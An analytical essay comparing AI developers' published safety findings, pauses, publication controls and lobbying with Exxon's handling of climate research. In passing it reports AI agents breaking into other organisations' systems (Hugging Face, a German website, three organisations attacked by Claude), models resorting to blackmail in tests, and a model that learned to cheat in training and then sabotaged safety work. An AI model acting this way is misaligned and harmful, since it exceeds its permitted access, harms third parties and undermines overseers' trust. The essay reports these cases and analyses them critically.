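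The advertising theory explains Anthropic's impressive figures better than the caveats published with them, which an advertiser would probably have left out. Favaro and Clark reported that a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but added that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. They also reported that Mythos Preview chose a better next step than a human researcher in 64 per cent of 129 research sessions, but explained that they had deliberately picked moments when the human had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

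The theory also doesn't explain why Anthropic would announce that Claude had hacked three organisations, since that gives people no reason to buy Claude. Mowshowitz is a persistent critic of the companies, but he says that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often reveal embarrassing or alarming things.

The suspicion about rules is harder to dismiss. A waiting period for new models would slow Anthropic, but a company near the front loses little if all its rivals slow down equally. Strom's complaint about evaluators depends on who would choose and pay them. Amodei answers that government agencies would do the testing or license the organisations that did. That would give Anthropic less control than Strom fears, provided the agencies are competent and independent.

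Even if every warning were self-serving, the AI companies would be exaggerating a danger, while Exxon played one down. But exaggeration can have a similar result, because people who decide that the warnings are marketing may also dismiss the test results and end up knowing as little about the risks as readers of Mobil's advertorials knew about the climate.

### Warnings that cost nothing

The Next Web compared the companies' warnings of June 2026 with what they did in the same fortnight. Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, and on 9 June released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. OpenAI filed for its own share offering on 8 June, the same day Altman and Pachocki called for a body that could slow the industry down. Both companies were also giving away extra use of their coding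 tools. The Next Web said they might sincerely want rules that bound everyone, but argued that publishing safety research and calling for international coordination "costs nothing". Neither company responded to its request for comment.

An older version of this objection uses Exxon itself. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined ExxonMobil issuing an admirable statement about climate change, promising to act responsibly at some later date. In the comments on a post by Akash on the Effective Altruism Forum, a former climate activist who once organised a protest outside Exxon's offices said the hypothetical rang true. Another commenter wanted people to treat AI companies' blogs "at worst as dangerous propaganda, at best as biased and compromised arguments". These critics judge a company by what it goes on selling, so they still compare it to Exxon even if it talks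 frankly about risk.

A warning is more believable when the person giving it has to give something up. On the day of Amodei's September essay, Altman told Fortune that an OpenAI share offering in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. He may have given up very little by saying so, because International Business Times reported that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier to expect a listing in 2027 at the soonest.

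Anthropic's sacrifices are better documented. Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He considered this delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

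Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and the price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that some funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. Anthropic also released the products that bring in money this year on schedule. The newsletter notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first pacing essay, and two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

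The objection that companies give up nothing by issuing warnings therefore applies better to June than to November. Anthropic has now given up some time, though it is unclear whether it has lost money.

### Who hears the findings

The essays reach far more people than the documents behind them. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that Amodei describes Anthropic's system cards and risk reports as hundreds of pages long and admits "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Few people outside the field will read that much, so most of the public will depend on journalists.

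Journalists do cover the warnings quickly, though not always accurately. A day after Anthropic published its June paper, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, carried a headline that said the company was urging a global pause on development. Favaro and Clark had asked only for the world to have the option of a pause, and expected Anthropic to join one if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Outlook India understated the Hugging Face attack, describing it as the misbehaviour of an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", so its readers would not have learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

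Test results do sometimes reach a wide audience. At a United Nations conference on AI in Geneva in 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told the audience that AI systems were "blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests". Anthropic itself had published the blackmail result a year earlier, so Russell could use a developer's own evidence against the industry while the models were still on sale.

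If AI companies had set out to reassure the public, as Exxon did, they would have failed, because Americans are worried about AI. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that wants stricter rules, quotes figures in which 67 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. Four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans. 80,000 Hours guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the Republicans in the November 2026 elections.

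But these polls measured worry rather than knowledge. Someone worried about job losses or schools may think AI is moving too fast without having heard of a single published safety test. The figures do not show how many Americans know that models have tried blackmail in simulated offices, or that developers' agents have attacked real companies. A pollster could find out by mixing published findings with invented ones and asking people which were real.

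Readership is also hard to establish. Supran and Oreskes estimated the audience for Exxon's papers from citations, but that method would miss almost everyone who hears about a system card through the news. The developers could publish how many people download each card. Without such figures, the claim that system cards inform the public rests on press coverage, which doesn't measure what people have learned.

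### Whether the findings changed what companies did

In 2026 the leading developers held some models back but weakened their promises to do so. Several had pledged to pause development if a model became dangerous enough and their safeguards fell short. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated theirs, and accused the companies of "moving the goalposts".

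Competition explains that change better than any published finding can, since the findings had grown more alarming over the previous year. Four months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one company would change who was in the lead but achieve much less than a joint pause. That is a reasonable argument about the world as a whole, but it also means that a developer can publish any finding about its own models and keep developing them as long as its rivals keep developing theirs.

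Anthropic was holding Mythos back during the same months, from February to June, most likely because of what the model could do. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to find flaws in important software, it uncovered more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and criminals could have used the same skill. A finding probably did lead the company to hold back here. But Anthropic's staff knew their test results before anyone else did, so the finding could have influenced the decision without being published.

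In August, OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks after its agents had behaved in unintended ways, The Indian Express reported, and then offered the model to a limited set of users. By then the attack on Hugging Face was public. OpenAI might have paused even if the attack had stayed secret, out of alarm at what its agents had done, but nobody can test that because there is no similar secret attack to compare it with.

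On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, its researchers had voiced safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. This decision came closer than any other in 2026 to what people hope safety-minded staff will achieve, but the staff achieved it internally, before the public had seen the model. Outside pressure may have helped them. Altman had publicly agreed two weeks earlier that the industry needed to slow down, and releasing a model his own researchers distrusted would have made him look insincere.

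Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest to explain. Amodei said that no particular incident caused it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. But the company was also under considerable outside pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares were listed. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. Earlier in the month, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year before.

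Most of these events came too late to have been the original cause of the delay. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share-offering documents on 26 October, saying it had "recently" postponed training for more than a month to protect the model from theft. The protest, the coalition's statement and METR's report all came later. Managers may have known roughly what METR would conclude, because its researchers had been working with Anthropic's internal data, but the protest and the coalition's statement could at most have affected how the company presented its decision.

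In September, Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and said that AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety. An incident at a rival, made public by its victim, seems to have slowed Anthropic more than anything in its own system cards. Anthropic's delay may also have had an ordinary commercial motive, since a stolen model would be a disaster for shareholders too.

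Other companies did not follow. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had welcomed the call for a slower pace.

Anthropic has done more than postpone one model. Nolan reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on more capable ones, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a pause of 60 to 90 days.

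Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see the new one. The newsletter accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a share-offering document carries legal risk. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm the rest. But Mowshowitz says that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges. In November Amodei said that training would start in January if Anthropic was satisfied with its progress by then, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

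## Who decides what a company's researchers may publish

Anthropic will judge for itself when its next model is safe enough to train, and it also chooses which of its findings outsiders can read. Exxon's managers had the same control over what their climate scientists published in the 1980s. Nobody has produced a climate paper that they stopped the modellers from publishing, and Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company did not suppress its science. But managers can shape the scientific record without blocking any paper, by requiring permission to publish and by deciding what to fund, whom to keep and which subjects to study.

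### Roger Cohen's letter

On 2 September 1982 Cohen wrote to A. M. Natkin, who worked in the science and technology office at Exxon's headquarters. He summarised the climate modelling and said that the group was ready to present it at conferences and in journals. Managers had discussed this on 24 August and, despite their worries about the press, agreed that Exxon should continue the research because it might affect future energy use and would give the company credentials. May quotes Cohen's letter in Exxon's defence because he added that the company had an ethical duty to let its scientists publish.

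Those reasons appear on the letter's last page, which some copies lack. The Connecticut attorney general's copy has only the first two pages and an attached timetable. ExxonMobil's lawyer filed a complete copy in the Massachusetts lawsuit in December 2020, as an exhibit to the *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*. Readers of the Connecticut copy miss the ethical argument, which helps ExxonMobil, and the talk of credentials, which helps its critics.

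Under Cohen's timetable, Hoffert would speak informally about the model at a Department of Energy meeting later that month, leaving out the carbon dioxide calculations, and the group would hand out copies of a draft paper there. In September the group would send a paper on the model in general to the *Journal of Geophysical Research*. In October Flannery would present the carbon dioxide calculations at a symposium that Exxon's foundation helped to pay for. Late in the year the group would submit another paper, on the effects of carbon dioxide.

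Cohen said in a footnote that the draft copies and the September paper both depended on the group receiving "formal publication clearance", the company's permission to publish, in time. He was confident enough to set dates before he had it, and the papers published in 1983 and 1984 show that managers allowed the main results through. But Cohen wrote of a duty to "permit" publication, which implies that the company could also refuse. He did not explain who granted clearance, how long it took or what counted as a reason to withhold it.

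### Why Exxon wanted papers

When Exxon's researchers asked for money in December 1978, they argued that scientists, the government and the company's own managers had to recognise the new team for its excellence. They saw no better way to earn that reputation than to study how fast the oceans take up carbon dioxide, which was a major unknown. They also expected the work to bring "great public relations value". Supran and Oreskes found that in 1984 Exxon's research company listed establishing a "scientific presence" through climate modelling among its aims.

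Exxon's motives for the research were only partly commercial. Harold Weinberg, a research manager, wrote in 1978 that the work might be a chance to use Exxon's resources for a project "aimed at benefitting mankind". His memo appears in the original Inside Climate News series, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The reporters also found that Exxon's researchers often said unbiased science would give the company legitimacy in helping to shape climate laws.

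This helps to explain why Exxon allowed its researchers to publish honest papers. Papers slanted towards the oil business would have earned the company no respect from scientists, and therefore no authority with officials. As long as Exxon wanted that authority, it had a reason to keep its papers accurate. But this did not mean it needed to publish many papers, or papers about the harm its products might do.

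### Money, staff and subject matter

In January 1981 Exxon's planners advised against a bigger research programme, citing among other reasons "no near term threat of legislation to control CO2", according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s*. On 18 June 1982 Natkin told Weinberg that the year's budget for carbon dioxide research would fall immediately from $900,000 to $385,000, and then to $150,000 the following year. He thought this would pay for enough expertise to follow new discoveries and answer inquiries. Exxon was then spending more than $600 million a year on research and development.

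Cohen signed the letter of 14 July that cancelled the work on the supertanker (listed by the document archive Climate Files as *1982 Letter Cutting Back Exxon CO2 Greenhouse Project*). Seven weeks later he urged Natkin to let the modellers publish. He made the best case for openness at Exxon while carrying out cuts that would leave its researchers with less to publish.

The cuts took time to affect publication. Exxon's scientists published their main modelling papers between 1983 and 1985, mostly from work they had begun before the cuts. Exxon's own list of climate publications contains no peer-reviewed papers from 1986 to 1990. In that period, Hansen testified to the Senate and Exxon's managers decided to emphasise uncertainty.

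ExxonMobil public affairs executive Kenneth Cohen has disputed that the company "curtailed" its research. Inside Climate News sent the budget documents to another spokesman, who declined to provide other figures. The cuts may have had an innocent explanation, since the company faced a budget squeeze in 1982. After oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, it also made deep staff cuts that went beyond climate research. The 1982 cuts were hardly part of the company's campaign to cast public doubt on climate science, which began six years later. A team of two or three people can also easily go several years without publishing a paper.

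The cuts still affected what anyone could later say about the science. Besides the tanker, Exxon's researchers had proposed testing about 100 bottles of old wine, probably all from one French château, to get a year-by-year record of how much carbon fossil fuels and cleared forests had each added to the air. Vines take their carbon from the air. Fossil fuels contain almost no carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays over thousands of years, so grapes grown in air with more fossil carbon contain less of it. A second form of carbon would have shown how much came from cleared forests. Exxon dropped the idea.

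In his November 1982 briefing, Glaser told managers that scientists still needed to determine the role of the oceans and were uncertain how much fossil fuels and deforestation had each contributed. He thought there was time for more study before anyone had to act. But Exxon had just abandoned experiments on both questions, so it was citing gaps in knowledge that it had decided to stop funding research to fill. It did not keep others from learning about them, since governments and universities were also studying both questions and the Columbia scientists published the tanker measurements.

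Managers could also influence what Exxon published through staffing. Haroon Kheshgi joined Exxon in 1986 and co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications that Supran and Oreskes studied, including 79 per cent of those that appeared after Exxon hired him. The file in which ExxonMobil lists its publications has the hidden title "Haroon's CV". Without him, ExxonMobil would have had few recent papers to point to when journalists asked questions in 2015. A company that relies this heavily on one researcher can change its whole scientific record by moving that person to other work.

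Some of the modellers who stayed later changed their views. Inside Climate News reported that Flannery survived the layoffs of the mid-1980s, rose to become the company's chief scientist, and by the early 1990s was a prominent sceptic of the science he had worked on. Roger Cohen wrote in 2008 that he had been convinced of human-caused warming while at Exxon but changed his mind after looking at the research more closely. He later helped lead a campaign to weaken the American Physical Society's statement that the evidence for warming was "incontrovertible".

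Cohen said his doubts began after he left Exxon, so the company can hardly have ordered them. Flannery's case is harder to judge because he was rising through the company as his views moved closer to its public position. Outsiders cannot tell whether Exxon rewarded his scepticism or promoted a capable scientist who happened to be sceptical. Either way, people who hope that staff will keep a company honest cannot assume that a researcher who publishes an alarming result will continue to press managers about it.

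Exxon's researchers also wrote very little about harm. Only ten of the 72 peer-reviewed publications discussed the effects of warming. Six acknowledged them, three expressed doubt and one did both. The rest were mainly about research methods and ways of limiting warming. But one of the ten, from 1994, used 2 °C of warming as an illustrative limit for protecting the climate and ecosystems, two years before the European Union adopted that figure. Expertise probably explains much of the narrow range, since Exxon had hired physicists and mathematicians, who had no particular reason to write about harvests or flooded coasts.

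People inside the company did discuss harm. In August 1981 Werner Glass, an Exxon scientist, drafted a reply for Edward David about the effects of fossil fuel use up to 2030. He expected changes "well short of catastrophic". Cohen thought this might be too reassuring. He wrote back on 18 August that it was "distinctly possible" that warming after 2030 would be catastrophic for a large part of the world's population, because the climate would still be responding to the carbon dioxide already in the air.

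Anderson objects that the Massachusetts attorney general quoted Cohen's warning of catastrophe but left out his agreement that "well short of catastrophic" was the best guess for 2030. Anderson is right about the omission, but Cohen was distinguishing between 2030 and the decades after it, so he doesn't withdraw his warning in the full memo.

Glaser's briefing included a similar warning, that melting of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by about five metres and flood Florida and Washington. He told managers they could use the briefing when talking to outsiders but could not give them copies. The warning came from scientists outside Exxon, so a determined reader could have found it in a library. It would have carried more weight with the public, and probably with Congress, if an oil company had published it.

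### Clearance at AI companies

Google DeepMind has tightened its rules for publishing research, according to a *Financial Times* investigation from April 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that certain papers faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also claimed the company had held back work showing Google's models to be weaker, and work on flaws in OpenAI's models. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it did not block papers on security flaws, and routinely published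 them after giving the company concerned a chance to fix the problem.

DeepMind's reported motive was to keep useful methods from its competitors. Exxon had much less reason to worry, because its climate research wouldn't have helped rivals sell more petrol. An AI company's commercial secrets and its safety findings often come from the same experiments. If the company blocks a paper on how a model learned to cheat, it can truthfully say that the paper would reveal how it trains its models, and outsiders can't tell whether it also wanted to avoid embarrassment.

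Delaying publication can matter almost as much as refusing it. Anthropic released three models between September and November 2026, so a finding that waits six months may describe a model that customers have already replaced. British lawmakers accused DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The report eventually appeared, but customers had been using the model without it.

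A company's clearance rules can't stop outsiders from testing what it sells. Most of the researchers who found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail worked for Anthropic, and Google had no say over whether they published. Outsiders can't test a model that the company hasn't released. The November 2025 paper on cheating used real tasks from Anthropic's training, so nobody else could have done the study if Anthropic had forbidden it.

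The best-documented dispute about internal research at a large technology company concerns Meta and children, though it is more about social media and virtual reality than AI models. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave the *Wall Street Journal* internal slides in which researchers at the company, then called Facebook, wrote that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries, and that on 11 other issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the teenage girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

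In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had blocked or altered research on the dangers children faced in virtual reality. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since the start of 2022. Meta did not say how many studies its lawyers had stopped or how much they had changed the approved ones, so the figure is not enough to refute the accusation.

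### Staff and money at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganised its safety and policy researchers several times. Around half of its safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). That October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. It spread the team's members among other groups and moved its economic researchers elsewhere in the company. Miles Brundage, who had led the team, wrote when he left that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. He thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits, and had helped write OpenAI's.

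The time a company gives its researchers also limits what they can find. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before release. Testers will find less in nine days than in two months, and a company can then publish everything they found.

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reprints the start of the article. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

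OpenAI responded that it had only widened the team's scope and that its economists still published rigorous work. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that it should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but as guidance to researchers it could easily discourage anyone whose study had found a problem without a solution.

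The public learned from Cunningham's resignation that researchers and managers disagreed, which it never learned about Exxon while the disagreement there was going on. But it did not learn what the unpublished research had found or whether a finished paper existed. Staff who leave can more easily report that a company is withholding research than release that research.

### What the companies study

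*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives the best count of what AI companies write about. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then searched titles and abstracts for keywords linked to risky uses.

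Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on pre-release work such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with the high-stakes problems that arise after release, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and errors that could get a company sued. They argue that companies have economic reasons not to study or publicise findings that might put off customers or attract regulators.

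The universities' figure was only 6 per cent, though, and university researchers don't need a company's permission to study misinformation. Company control is probably not the main reason so few researchers study these subjects. By the study's own counts, companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did. Depending on how the totals are read, the companies' share was at least about 15 per cent and the universities' share was at most 13 per cent.

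Strauss and colleagues' count also leaves out system cards, where Anthropic first reported its model's attempts at blackmail, and they did not collect papers from Meta's website. Their data end two months before Anthropic's card appeared.

Their stronger point is that outside researchers mostly cannot see the companies' records of what users ask, how models answer and what goes wrong. When companies share data with academics, they usually restrict it heavily and insist on approving publication. Strauss and colleagues also note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing users' identities, covered app users but not business customers. So universities may avoid the subject partly because they can't get the data, which would give the companies some responsibility for both figures.

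The AI companies' omissions are almost the reverse of Exxon's. Exxon's scientists published the physics of climate change and said little about disaster. AI researchers describe disasters in detail, including sabotage and blackmail in simulated offices, but say much less about how ordinary use affects the people who rely on the products. Meta's leaked slides about teenage girls were valuable because they dealt with real users, and Meta had not chosen to publish them.

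### What would show who is in control

Exxon's papers show what management allowed its researchers to publish, and the same is true of every safety paper an AI company has released. Outsiders would need to know about the unpublished papers to judge how much freedom researchers have.

Companies could start by publishing their clearance rules, including who decides, how long they may take, on what grounds they may refuse and whether researchers can appeal. Publishing even a strict rule would be informative. If a company allowed refusals only to protect trade secrets or to keep dangerous instructions from spreading, a researcher given a different reason would know that managers had broken the rule.

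Companies could also count refusals, though totals alone could mislead. Suppose researchers submit 200 papers in a year and managers refuse ten, or 5 per cent. If 20 of the papers reported serious faults in the company's own models, and managers refused eight of those, they blocked 40 per cent of the unwelcome papers and about 1 per cent of the others. A useful count would separate the two groups and include long delays and papers that researchers withdrew after managers objected.

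Researchers may also never submit a paper they expect managers to refuse, or never begin the study. Medicine partly addresses this problem by requiring researchers to register many clinical trials before they start, so outsiders can notice when the results never appear. AI developers could register their main safety tests in the same way. Regularly publishing figures on safety staff and computing budgets would help reveal the kind of decline that Inside Climate News could document at Exxon only after three decades.

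The most convincing evidence would come from outsiders who could publish without the company's permission. Exxon's tanker project is a good precedent, because the Columbia geochemists were free to publish its measurements and did so after the company lost interest.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Those evaluators could play a similar role. Musk's reply to Amodei did not commit xAI to anything.

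By the end of November, both companies had kept the promise only in part. Mowshowitz judged that neither was giving evaluators all the access it had described. But METR, whose researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data, published its own estimate that month of how fast the company's models were improving. That is a good sign, because a cautious company might prefer to announce such a finding itself. In August, METR had also published its own account of the Hugging Face attack, although the victim had already made the attack public.

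Access like an employee's would not be enough on its own, since Cohen and Flannery had it and still needed clearance to publish. Evaluators would also need a written right to publish their conclusions. The company could remove only trade secrets and dangerous technical details, and would have to do so by a fixed deadline. Without that right, evaluators' findings may reach the public only through the company's own documents, as Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 did. Anthropic included that advice in its system card but could have left it out.

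An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or continued access has a reason to soften its reports, even if its contract lets it publish whatever it likes. Amodei has proposed that government agencies do the testing or license the testers. This would reduce that pressure, but it needs a law that Congress has not passed. Until then, a developer can stop working with an evaluator whose report it dislikes.

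## Whether AI companies' lobbying contradicts their published findings

Congress has not passed a law to license outside testers, and the companies such a law would cover will influence whether it does. They lobby on AI bills, and some of their executives fund election campaigns. Exxon lobbied too, but its critics objected to the company contradicting its own science in public and did not call the lobbying dishonest in itself. An AI developer contradicts its own science in the same way only if its argument against a rule depends on its published findings being wrong.

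### What the companies asked lawmakers for

The Future of Life Institute has a record of companies' positions on AI regulation up to July 2025. The institute wants stricter AI rules, but readers can check the record because it links to the letters and news reports behind it. The record covers the European Union's AI Act, two state bills, and preemption, a federal rule that stops states from enforcing their own laws on a subject. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers test their largest models for serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act makes frontier developers report on catastrophic risks and safety incidents.

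| Company | EU AI Act, 2022–23 | SB 1047, 2024 | RAISE Act, 2025 | Preemption, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lobbied to weaken it | Opposed | None recorded | For |
| Anthropic | None recorded | Sought changes, then cautiously supported | None recorded | Against |
| Google | Lobbied to weaken it | Opposed | Trade groups opposed | For |
| Meta | Lobbied to weaken it | Opposed | Trade groups opposed | For |

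Anthropic's record is more mixed than its row in the table suggests. Its objections to SB 1047 helped soften the bill, and Amodei then told the governor that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act in 2025. The companies split differently over SB 53, California's disclosure law. Anthropic supported it, OpenAI argued against it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it.

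Most of the companies' arguments could be right even if models blackmail people in tests. OpenAI said that SB 1047 would hold back innovation and drive advanced research abroad. Google said that state oversight would fragment the rules, and Meta thought the bill was too broad.

One argument the companies made in Europe is harder to defend. OpenAI told EU officials that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use, and Google wanted the rules to apply instead to the companies that build on the models. That makes sense if the danger comes from how customers use a model. It does not fit Anthropic's November 2025 finding that a model which learned to cheat in training went on to sabotage safety work, or the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test with no customer involved. Neither had happened in 2022 or 2023,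 when the companies made this argument, so they were not contradicting their own findings then, but they would be if they made the same argument today.

The European lobbying also took place largely out of public view. Axios (2025) described the top companies' public message in those years as "begging for regulation and warning of dangers". Asking for rules in public while asking officials for weaker ones resembles Exxon's behaviour more than any of the arguments does on its own. It is not quite the same, since a company can want some rules and dislike the ones proposed, but outsiders could not judge whether that was the explanation until reporters obtained the details. In the United States, federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and the money it spent, but the company need not disclose what it asked for.

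Google and Meta also had allies who could object for them. Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which both have ties to the two companies, urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. The AI Alliance, which has ties to Meta, also wrote to oppose it. A trade group's letter does not prove what any one member thinks. Exxon could also avoid objecting in its own name when the Global Climate Coalition spoke for the oil industry.

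### OpenAI's change of position

By March 2025, when OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, spoke to Axios, the big AI companies had stopped asking for regulation and were talking about growth and beating China. According to a May 2026 summary by Axios (2026), Lehane's view was that AI companies needed light regulation and government contracts.

Three weeks later, OpenAI (2026) published a fuller list of requests in its public policy agenda of 3 June. It supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, and wanted Congress to require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test the most capable models. It still supported preemption, but only of state laws on the same risks and only with a comprehensive federal framework in place. That was a real change from 2025, when it had asked for preemption to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In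 2026 it also supported SB 3444, a state bill that would have limited developers' liability for some of the most serious harms.

On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reporting, much of which OpenAI had objected to in SB 1047 two years earlier. He said that states should keep legislating in the meantime, and endorsed four California bills:

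- SB 813, on approving independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these before, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what AI could do. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That was true by 2026, but it leaves out that the company had argued against the bill while legislators were still deciding.

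OpenAI risked little by endorsing the four bills, because they had already passed the legislature. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the same day. The request for incident reporting was more significant, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into other companies' systems and such a law would have covered those break-ins. Lehane wanted developers to notify an organisation promptly if their models got past its security and gained material access to its systems.

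But OpenAI was slow to report such incidents itself. The same article cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known for weeks without making it public. Lehane's proposed rule would probably have required OpenAI to warn the site's owner.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Exxon, which became less candid as limits on its product grew more likely. I think the simplest explanation for the change in September is the one Lehane gave, along with the embarrassment of Hugging Face. He could be sincere and still want rules that suited OpenAI. He asked that the rules cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave open models alone, which would also keep smaller firms from lobbying against them.

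### Who pays for the campaigns

The largest political fund favoring light regulation is Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists its donors from federal filings up to the end of March 2026. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These four donors gave $75 million of the $75.5 million the super PAC had raised. OpenAI itself is not listed as a donor.

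The network claimed more money than it had reported. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (April 2026), the network had announced over $140 million for Leading the Future and its affiliates. Some of that was presumably pledges, and some may have gone to affiliates that do not have to report donors.

Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, is on the other side. Anthropic has given its non-profit arm, Public First Action, $40 million in two equal payments. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* reported that Anthropic barred the group from using the July payment to influence any election. The February payment seems to have had fewer restrictions. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the recipient as a group backing congressional candidates, and the group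 launched advertisements supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn on the day of the announcement. Even the restricted money helps with elections indirectly, because it pays for work that the group would otherwise fund from other donations.

Anthropic's staff gave money separately. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reported that Amodei gave $1 million and several employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter.

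| Giver | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Their own | Leading the Future | $50 million |
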